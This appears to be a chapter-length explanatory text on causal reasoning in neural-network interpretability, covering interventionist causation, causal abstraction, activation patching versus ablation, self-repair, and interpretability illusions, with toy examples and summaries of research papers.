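An inactive neuron can be a cause too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a gardener who fails to water a plant, which then dies. On the interventionist theory, the omission caused the death because watering the plant would have saved it, though theories that require energy to pass from cause to effect imply otherwise. Similarly, on the interventionist theory, a neuron that stays at zero for pictures of bookcases helps cause the answer "bookcase" if raising its activation would have changed that answer.

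A variable can also be a cause of another without having any overall effect on it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe X as a direct cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Suppose Y = X + C, where C is a backup component that computes 1 − X. Lowering X from 1 to 0 raises C from 0 to 1, so Y stays at 1. If the experimenter holds C at 0 while lowering X, Y falls to 0. X is therefore a direct cause of Y, although ablating X alone doesn't change Y. Self-repair can produce the same pattern in real networks.

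### When does a change count as an intervention?

Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. The reading predicts a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by moving the needle. An experiment could still suggest otherwise. If the experimenter checks the air pressure before setting the needle, and sets it to match, low readings will still precede storms. A drug trial can mislead in another way, when patients recover because they expect the treatment to work. Woodward's four conditions on an intervention exclude such cases:

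1. The intervention alone determines X, cutting it off from its earlier causes.
2. The intervention affects Y only through X. The drug trial violates this condition, because giving the drug also raises patients' expectations.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who consults the air pressure violates this condition.
4. The intervention leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for any that lie between X and Y.

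These conditions use the word "cause", so the theory doesn't reduce causation to anything more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that this circularity is harmless, because an experimenter can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y.

The earlier patch overwrites the layer-10 activation at "Italy" with the one saved at "France". Y is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Whether the patch meets the conditions depends on what we take X to be.

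| What the intervention must do | If X is the whole activation at "Italy" | If X is the country that the activation encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Determine X by itself | Holds by construction, because the code overwrites every number | Holds if the activation really encodes the country |
| Affect Y only through X | Holds by construction, because the code changes nothing else | Fails if the two activations differ in some other way that affects the answer |
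| Have no cause that affects Y by another route | Holds if the experimenter runs the same prompt with and without the patch | Holds on the same condition |
| Leave Y's other causes alone | Holds by construction, because later activations change only through the patch | Fails if the patch also changes other properties that affect the answer |

Few experiments in medicine or economics come as close to the ideal as those described in the middle column. But researchers usually want to know about something that a list of thousands of numbers encodes, such as a country or the truth of a statement, rather than whether the list itself matters. The conditions do not automatically hold for what the numbers encode.

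SAE features raise the same problem. Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an experimenter removes the first when its strength is 1. The activation's dot product with d₂ then falls by 0.6. If later layers detect the second feature through that dot product, the experimenter has changed two causes at once and can't attribute the whole effect to the first.

Steering adds a vector αv to whatever the earlier layers computed, so the activation still depends on its earlier causes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant value, from soft ones, which give it a new rule. Overwriting an activation is a hard intervention, whereas steering is a soft one whose new rule is the old rule plus αv.

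For some variables, it isn't clear what an intervention would be. In the earlier two-dimensional example of a truth probe, the activation was h = y(1, 0) + s(1, 1), where y marked truth and s was unrelated to it. The probe's score was h·(1, −1). Adding either (1, −1) or (2, 0) to a false statement's activation raises the score from −1 to 1. Suppose the output is y + 2s. Adding (2, 0) raises the output by 2, but adding (1, −1) leaves it unchanged because it also lowers s by 1. The effect of raising the probe's score to 1 therefore depends on which vector is added.

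By Woodward's definition, the score still causes the output, since one of the pushes changes it. Woodward also considers a stricter definition, which the probe's score does not meet, requiring every intervention that makes the same change in X to make the same change in Y. He regards the two definitions as different ways of making causal language more precise, each with its own advantages. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention can reliably identify it. It also suggests that researchers are unlikely to find a general method for choosing variables.

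### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder:

- **Association:** What does observing X tell us about Y? We write this as P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that X has the value x.
- **Intervention:** What would happen to Y if someone set X? We write this as P(Y | do(X = x)).
- **Counterfactual:** In this particular case, where X and Y had certain values, what would Y have been if X had been different?

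A storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, so P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), but forcing the reading low does not change the chance of a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm). CKA scores, probe accuracies and the texts that most activate an SAE feature are all evidence of association. The average effect of an ablation or a steering vector is evidence about intervention. Patching an activation on one particular prompt is evidence about a counterfactual, because it shows what the model would have done on that prompt if the activation had been different.

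Collecting more recordings doesn't always reveal what an intervention would do. Suppose a neuron computes Y = 2X + U from an input X, and the output is Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V are unrecorded influences. Substituting for Y gives Z = 7X + W, with W = 3U + V. Both equations for Z fit the same recordings, but the original implies that raising Y by 1 will raise Z by 3, while the rewritten one implies no change. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses equations of this form to show that two systems of equations can imply the same observed correlations but different effects of interventions. A researcher with access to the network's weights can determine which description is right.

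Average effects can hide effects on individual prompts. Suppose two units, u and s, are each 0 or 1, independently and equally often, and the network answers "yes" when they match. Whether an experimenter sets u to 1 or to 0 on every prompt, half the answers are "yes". Someone who reported only the share of "yes" answers would conclude that u has no effect, yet changing u flips the answer on every prompt. Woodward's definition avoids this mistake because it refers to background circumstances, and u causes the answer when s is held fixed.

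Experimenters can directly measure counterfactuals in a neural network that other sciences have to infer. They can run the same prompt twice with a single change between runs, provided that any random sampling is switched off or repeated exactly. A doctor can't do this with a patient, because there is no way to return a treated patient to the starting point and withhold the treatment.

### If nearly every neuron is a cause, which ones matter?

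Woodward's definition is easy to satisfy. In a large network, a big enough change to almost any neuron will shift some logit slightly. Franklin-Hall (2016) observes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that interventionism makes it easy to count almost anything as causally relevant, whether biological, psychological or social. If so, finding that a neuron has a causal role is unsurprising.

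Woodward answers that his definition is only a minimum, and that true causal claims can differ in other properties. He has proposed three, which Calcott (2017) summarizes. Stability is how well a causal relation holds up across contexts, proportionality is whether the descriptions of cause and effect match in level of detail, and specificity is how finely the cause controls the effect.

The unit u is a very unstable cause because raising it produces "yes" when s is 1 and "no" when s is 0. The truth direction that Marks and Tegmark learned from statements about cities was more stable because it also changed LLaMA-2's judgments about Spanish translations.

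Woodward illustrates proportionality with a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The claim that a scarlet target causes pecking is true, but it omits that any other shade of red would too. Suppose an image classifier answers "dog" whenever a certain neuron exceeds 0.5. Saying that a value of 0.9 causes the answer is likewise too narrow, while saying that a value above 0.5 causes it is proportionate. A claim can also be too broad. Ablating the entire state of the Sudoku-solving network HRM lowered its accuracy, so the state was a cause, but the ablation doesn't show which differences in the state mattered.

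The activation at the country token is a specific cause if patching in France's gives "Paris", patching in Japan's gives "Tokyo", and so on. A component that can only switch the model between answering and producing nonsense is much less specific. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues measure this property with information theory and show that it isn't well defined until someone chooses a probability for each value of the cause. If an experimenter patches in eight countries equally often and always gets the right capital, the patch determines log₂ 8 = 3 bits of the answer. If France makes up 93% of the patches and the other seven countries 1% each, the figure is only 0.56 bits, although the network is the same. A claim about specificity should therefore state which interventions the experimenter tried and how often.

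These properties explain why many causes are uninteresting, but they don't measure the size of an effect. For example, a neuron that always raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.001 is a stable cause with a very small effect.

Franklin-Hall and another philosopher, Weslake, also object that fundamental physics always contains the answers to more questions about what would have happened than a higher-level theory does, so interventionists should always prefer it, except where the calculations are impractical. A network's counterpart to fundamental physics is its complete list of weights. Geiger and colleagues point out that the weights and activations already account for everything a model does.

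Woodward replies that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes, and that being able to derive the outcome in principle isn't enough. For example, in the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, adds that moderately abstract explanations are the best at identifying interventions that would have changed the outcome. On either reply, someone who has all of a model's weights can still lack an explanation of why it gave a particular answer.

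### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction checks whether a simpler description of a network is faithful to its internal causes. Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The two-step procedure is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model.

Let the network have two hidden neurons, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, whose sum is the output. The researcher tests the hypothesis by swapping values between runs:

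1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on (10, 20, 40), and save h₁, which is 30.
3. Work out what the two-step procedure would give for the original numbers if S were 30. The result is 30 + 3 = 33.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite h₁ with 30. The output is 33, as predicted.

If the network had added b and c first, swapping in that intermediate sum would have given 1 + 60 = 61. Both networks produce the same output for every ordinary input, so we can distinguish them only by intervening on them or inspecting their weights.

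Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention. It is also called activation patching. If the network's output matches the procedure's after every swap, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. When the match is imperfect, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

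τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω takes i to the corresponding intervention on the high-level model, and τ translates the network's state into a state of that model. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model.

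In trained networks, a variable such as S rarely has a dedicated neuron. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which a network receives two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match, where each pair is either "same" or "different". A natural procedure is to compare the objects within each pair, then compare the two results. Researchers found no set of neurons in a trained network that corresponded to these steps, but they did find the steps after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

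### Can any network implement any algorithm?

Letting researchers transform the activations before intervening creates a difficulty. Suppose another adding network has hidden neurons D = a + b and T = a + b + c, and its output is T. The network computes T directly from the inputs and never uses D, so overwriting D with 30 leaves the output for (1, 2, 3) at 6.

But suppose we define S = D and R = T − D. R always equals c, and the output always equals S + R. To set S to 30 while leaving R at 3, an experimenter sets D to 30 and T to 33. The output is then 33, as the two-step procedure predicts, and every other swap will match its predictions too. By this standard, the network implements the procedure, and an unused neuron counts as its first step. Geiger and colleagues construct a logic circuit with the same property. The transformation in the adding example is linear, so a rule that permits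 only linear maps wouldn't exclude it.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago. They argued that if any mapping from physical to computational states is allowed, the claim that a system computes something is trivial. David Chalmers and others replied that the parts of the system must also stand in the right causal relations. A theorem by Sutter and others (2025), which Geiger and colleagues describe, shows that this requirement doesn't avoid the problem if the maps are unrestricted. For any algorithm and any network that meets a few conditions, some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. Roughly, the network must solve the task, be large enough to accommodate the algorithm, and lose almost no information between layers.

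Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in such cases. An experimenter can use the map to control the network, so on a purely interventionist view nothing is missing. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually observe only a small sample of a model's behavior and want to predict the rest, including how the model will handle new versions of a task or change with further training.

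Suppose further training changes the first hidden neuron in each of the two adding networks so that it computes a − b. In the original network, that neuron is h₁, and the answer for (1, 2, 3) changes to −1 + 3 = 2, as we would expect from the two-step procedure. In the network with the unused neuron, it is D, and the answer remains 6. The procedure fits both networks perfectly before the training, but it correctly predicts the effect of the training only in the original network.

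On this view, a researcher should prefer maps whose variables are native to how the network works. Geiger and colleagues mention a case in which variables found through linear maps helped predict how models would respond to altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They offer no rule for choosing admissible maps in advance, and expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks, so much of the problem becomes empirical. If someone fits a flexible map and reports near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on similar inputs, the result is little evidence of how the network works until the map also succeeds on inputs of a different kind.

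### Does representing something require using it?

Researchers often say that a network "represents" a property when a probe can read it. Many philosophers ask for more. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives three criteria, which Geiger and colleagues summarize. An internal state represents a property in a task if:

- the state carries information about the property;
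- the system uses that information to perform the task;
- the state can misrepresent the property.

Unit 2 of the toy layer carries information but does not meet the requirement of use. Unit 1 meets both requirements, and it would misrepresent a car if an unusual photograph of one gave the unit the value +1.

The possibility of error helps to settle what a state represents. Suppose a state has a high value for the false sentence "The city of Paris is not in France". The state is inaccurate here if it represents truth, but it may be accurate if it represents how predictable the text is. As Geiger and colleagues recognize, though, for any set of errors someone can invent a more complicated property that the state tracks perfectly. Calling something an error therefore requires a reason to prefer a simpler account that fits the network slightly less well. The simpler account might, for example,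 predict new cases better.

The best argument for requiring that a system use the information it represents is that information can be found almost everywhere. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's objection to the "decoder's dictum" rests on the same distinction between the information an experimenter can extract and the information the brain uses.

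Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, show how much the difference can matter. They built two models of the fusiform face area, a human brain region that responds strongly to faces. Both predicted its activity as a weighted sum of units in one layer of AlexNet. One was fitted with ordinary ridge regression, while the other allowed only positive weights and favored using few units. The two models predicted the brain's responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. Prince and colleagues then disabled the 1% of AlexNet units with the largest weights in each model and recorded which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet's performance fell most on. The two patterns of decline had a correlation of only 0.149.

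With the positive, sparse model, several of the worst-affected categories, such as trombones, had pictures that often contain faces. With the ridge model, the worst-affected categories included container ships and poles. Prince and colleagues disabled units in AlexNet rather than in a brain, and they used data from one person, so the experiment can't show which model is right about the face area. It shows that two models can predict activity equally well but imply very different causal roles.

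Decoding also has a serious defense, since information that a linear probe can read is in a form that later layers could easily use. In *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, Kieval (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually use "representation" in a fairly modest sense, to mean information that later processes can read out, so information can count as a representation just by being available. Availability can also matter when a task changes. BERT, for example, seemed to make slight use of phrase boundaries, but only when the word it was predicting was hidden. A definition that requires use in one particular task would miss information that is available for use in another.

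The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "represents". Everyone in the debate can accept that unit 2 carries information and that the network ignores it. A researcher who says that a model "represents" deception should still make clear which claim the evidence supports, because a probe tests only the first of Harding's criteria.

### Similarity as evidence of a shared mechanism

Similarity between whole systems may be better evidence about causes than the decodability of one property. Kieval defends using RSA this way to compare networks with brains. No two brains or networks have matching neurons, so a comparison that required matching neurons would rule out shared representations from the start. RSA omits this detail by design, as idealized models do elsewhere in science. If the same pairs of images produce similar activity in a brain and in a network trained to recognize objects,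 the two may share a causal pattern at a more abstract level. Kieval describes the inference from similarity to mechanism as indirect.

The argument is strongest when the systems do the same task and the similarity holds across many varied inputs, because coincidence is then a less plausible explanation. It also leads to a test, because if two systems share a causal pattern, corresponding interventions should have corresponding effects in both.

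Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control*, argue that similarity scores alone can't establish a shared mechanism. Different scores measure different properties of the activity, and researchers seldom give theoretical reasons for choosing one. Regression can also build a "synthetic neuron" out of information that the network doesn't use to recognize objects. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that a study that only describes the structure of representations doesn't count as "mechanistic" interpretability under the narrow technical definition.

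Grujičić and Illari examine two studies that go further. Bashivan and others used a network to design images that drove chosen sites in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, beyond their usual maximum activity. Sexton and Love replaced a network layer with brain data and tested whether the network still worked, much as in model stitching.

Designing an image to control V4 severely tests the network's predictions. But if the question is what V4 contributes to recognition, the image isn't an intervention on V4 in Woodward's sense, because it also affects other parts of the visual system that could influence recognition independently of V4. Swapping brain data into the network comes closer to a test of function, but it intervenes on the network, not on the brain. Grujičić and Illari conclude that such work has improved prediction and control but has not yet provided an explanation, because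 the evidence still supports conflicting accounts of which part performs which operation.

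## When do ablation and patching mislead?

An intervention can meet all of Woodward's conditions and still mislead, because it shows only what happens when one thing changes in one way. Ablation and patching make different changes, so they can give conflicting results for the same component.

### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose components A and B both take the value 1 when a prompt mentions France and 0 when it mentions Italy. The network computes max(A, B) and answers "Paris" if the result is 1. Copying either component from the France run into the Italy run raises the result from 0 to 1. But setting either one to zero in the France run changes nothing, because the other is still 1. Someone who only patched would conclude that each component controls the answer, while someone who only ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero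 lowers the result to 0, which shows that the components are redundant.

The direction of a patch matters too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes denoising, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, from noising, which does the reverse. In this example, noising agrees with ablation. If the network needs both components, so that its output is min(A, B), the pattern reverses:

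| Intervention | Output if either is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A from the France run into the Italy run (denoising) | Rises to 1 | Stays at 0 |
| Copy A from the Italy run into the France run (noising) | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Set A to zero in the France run | Stays at 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Set A and B to zero in the France run | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |

Patching in both directions therefore helps to distinguish components that can replace each other from components that depend on each other.

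Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a more general result for networks whose components add up to a score, with the sign of the score deciding the answer. Let α be a component's value and β the weight that the score gives it. A patch carries the value from a donor prompt to a receiver prompt, while an ablation deletes the component on the receiver prompt. The score changes by

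patching: β(α_donor − α_receiver)

ablation: −βα_receiver

Patching a component measures how much its contribution differs between two prompts, while ablating it measures the size of its contribution on one prompt. Either effect can be large when the other is small. For example, suppose the sign of a score determines the answer, and the score is the sum of two components that each equal 1 on the donor prompt and −½ on the receiver prompt. The receiver's score is −1. Patching either component raises it to ½ and changes the answer, but setting either one to zero raises it only to −½. Conversely, if a component equals 5 on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but setting it to zero lowers the score by 5.

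Khemais found a milder disagreement between patching and ablation in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. A marker indicated whether the network should take the displayed key literally or unscramble it first. Patching the output of one MLP flipped 85% of answers. After Khemais ablated the weights that fed the same site, the network still answered 57% of the scrambled questions correctly, and nearly all its errors came from taking the key literally. The ablation hurt performance, but far less than the patching result might suggest.

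The theorem assumes that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged. Khemais shows that deleting an attention head generally violates this assumption, because the MLP in the same layer receives the head's output. Across 39 ablations of small transformers, the larger this kind of interaction was, the worse the simple theory predicted the answers (rank correlation −0.83).

### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that other layers can compensate for an ablated layer, which hides the damage. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, using factual prompts in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the predicted token's logit through the model's final weights. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit after later layers respond.

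McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They call this compensation by attention layers the Hydra effect. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and would be an obvious reason to develop backups.

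Self-repair usually hides only part of an ablation's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, on the tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. After a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name. Ablating all three changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. But ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

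Gong and colleagues find backups by comparing a component's importance before and after removing the main heads:

growth = effect of ablating it when the main heads are gone − effect of ablating it when they are present

This score separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the AUROC to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. Preventing the selected heads from responding after the main heads were removed also sharply reduced the margin, which confirms that the selected heads did the repair.

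A search for backups can also fail to find any. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that process whether something is alive. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behavior. After removing the circuit it had found in each of four models, the study repeated the search and found almost nothing that could take over. As the paper points out, this doesn't rule out a larger backup or one that a different search would find.

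The word "backup" may be misleading, because ablation can appear to trigger self-repair even when no other component has switched on to compensate. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that takes the first as input subtracts 0.6, leaving the logit at 0.4. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.4, although the neuron's direct effect was 1.

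Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They tested four language models on pairs of true and false statements. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the effect on the model's verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their value on one statement (λ = 1) through the midpoint (λ = 0) to their value on its partner (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted

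contribution = a + γλ

A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the core signal is weak enough, whereas the contribution of a component that always opposes the core should follow a straight line with a negative slope γ. Of the 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their output weights favored or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Whether later components act as dormant backups or always oppose the core, ablating only the core neurons would understate what those neurons contribute.

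The same scale shows why the choice of ablation matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, removes the difference between the two statements. Setting it to 0 pushes it far past the false value, to λ = −4. Resampling from another true statement might leave it close to 5 and remove almost nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also mentions optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage. If a conclusion changes with the replacement value, the ablation alone doesn't support it.

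When many components carry the same information, researchers can remove the direction those components share instead of finding each one. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units perform explicit logical operations. One unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit hardly changed the predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a sentence-boundary direction, the ratio was 228. These ratios don't measure the absolute damage, and removing one direction may leave other copies of the information.

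Ablating several components tests redundancy only if they do the same job on the same prompt. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used the same name task in GPT-2 small. Patching one attention head recovered 102% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but ablating 15 SAE features together left 98% of answers correct. Munigety takes this as evidence of redundant pathways, though the features were selective for particular names, and the top ten each favored a different one. Most of the 15 probably had little to do with the answer on any one prompt, so ablating them all was much closer to ablating one relevant feature than to ablating 15.

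### Missed causes and broken chains

Philosophers have long debated similar cases. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined, and the bottle would still break without one of the throws. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would otherwise have broken the bottle, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's.

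Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. An experimenter can detect preemption by ablating the component already known to matter and retesting the others. Overdetermination is harder to detect because ablating either component alone has no visible effect. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller therefore recommends activating components when they are inactive, as well as ablating them when they are active. In the max(A, B) example, switching A on in the Italy run reveals its role.

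More varied prompts also help. A detector of geographical terms and a detector of political terms might both promote country names and look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions. On other questions, only one of them would be active.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components in a neural network usually add up, so each one is measurable. In Khemais's example, deleting either component halves the score even though the answer stays the same. Measuring logits instead of counting changed answers would detect this effect.

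Mueller also warns against chaining causes together. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who survives by ducking. The boulder causes the ducking and the ducking causes the survival, but the boulder doesn't cause the survival, since the hiker would also have survived without it. The earlier network with the output X + C, where C computes 1 − X, has the same structure. X affects C and C affects the output, but changing X and letting C respond doesn't change the output. Experimenters therefore have to test separately whether the first component affects the output. Chaining is safer when all information from the first component passes through the second and the first can set the second to any value, but single neurons rarely meet these conditions.

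Requiring every component to affect the final output can make the search miss steps that matter inside the network. An earlier study found an attention feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but its circuit didn't show where the feature came from. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's own activation as the outcome and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number sequences, and then to detectors of increasing sequences.

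### Edits that take activations where they never go

An edit can also work by putting the network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disk, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough swaps of this kind will move activations out of almost any region except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

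They also measured this divergence for three methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a linear map of the activations so that swapping part of the mapped activation between runs gives the answers a simpler causal model predicts. For all three, the edited activations differed more from the natural ones than the natural ones differed from each other.

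Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if the edit lies in the null space of the later layers, as any edit to unit 2 of the toy layer does. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim, because an edit can change an intermediate step without changing the output. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs, or causes a dormant change, which affects behavior only in some contexts.

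Their main example has four input numbers and three ReLU units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the sum of its units is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the effect of adding this difference to the class-B activations.

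| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the answer "A", but the first does so only through unit 3, which never fires on a natural input. Judged by the answers alone, the experiment appears to confirm that the direction separates the classes as intended. Checking which units the first edit switches on reveals the pathway through unit 3.

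The same edit can cause a dormant change. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a context signal v. On natural inputs, the network can answer "C" only if v exceeds 1.25. After the first edit, 0.75 is enough, because unit 3 also supports "C". An experimenter who tested the edit only with v = 0 would see nothing wrong, but with v = 1 the answer would change to "C".

Testing several contexts can reveal how fragile a result is. Munigety reworded the prompts in the name task and found that the SAE features fired nearly as strongly as before, but ablating one lowered the correct name's margin by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 on the original wording.

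To keep edits closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues used an additional training loss, the counterfactual latent loss. It trains the map that DAS uses to make the edit and leaves the network itself unchanged:

L = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½cos(ĥ, c)

Here ĥ is the edited activation, and c is an average of natural activations that have the properties the edit was meant to produce. If an edit should change the country to France and leave everything else unchanged, c is an average of activations from real prompts about France that match in those other respects. The loss falls as ĥ approaches c in position and direction.

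Adding a small amount of this loss to the usual DAS objective reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without making the swaps less successful. Grant and colleagues then modified the loss to compare only the parts of ĥ and c that correspond to the variables under study, and trained the map on this loss alone. In an artificial task with ten classes, average divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of swaps still succeeded. Maps trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in success on these classes.

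The modified loss has been tried only on simple artificial tasks, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways are removed. In their ReLU example, the average of the two natural class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), but all three units are zero there, so the network doesn't recognize this average as an A. Moving edited activations toward an average can therefore still leave them in an unnatural state, as can replacing them with an average in mean ablation.

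### The subspace-patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and others, describes a hidden pathway that patching can create even when the edit looks small. It arises when an experimenter patches along a direction that combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary between the prompts.

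Suppose three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output normally equals x because of the third neuron, since the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. Let x be 5 on the donor prompt and 1 on the receiver, so the activations differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the receiver from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which raises the output from 1 to 5. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch did not change the third neuron. The difference in the first neuron determined the size of the edit, and patching along this direction added half of that difference to the second neuron.

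Patching the two parts separately exposes the illusion. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second has the same value in both runs, so patching either one alone changes nothing. A more general check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next layer, then test whether patching still changes the output. The inner layer of an MLP usually has many such directions because it is wider than the output.

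Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole activation can also help. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports an experiment by Makelov and others in which patching an illusory direction in an MLP reduced the model's logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP didn't reduce it (the measured reduction was −8%). It would be strange for part of a natural change to have such a large effect when the whole change doesn't.

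But *Whose Effect Is It?* also shows that this comparison isn't decisive. In the three-neuron example, patching everything raises the output to 5, just as the illusory patch does, so the comparison doesn't detect the illusion. It can also give a false positive. Makelov and others had validated one direction in the residual stream as faithful to the model's computation, yet patching it had a larger effect than patching the whole state. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help either, since patching along one direction never changes an activation by more than the full difference between the two runs.

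Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition can reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they also say the examples advanced the field.

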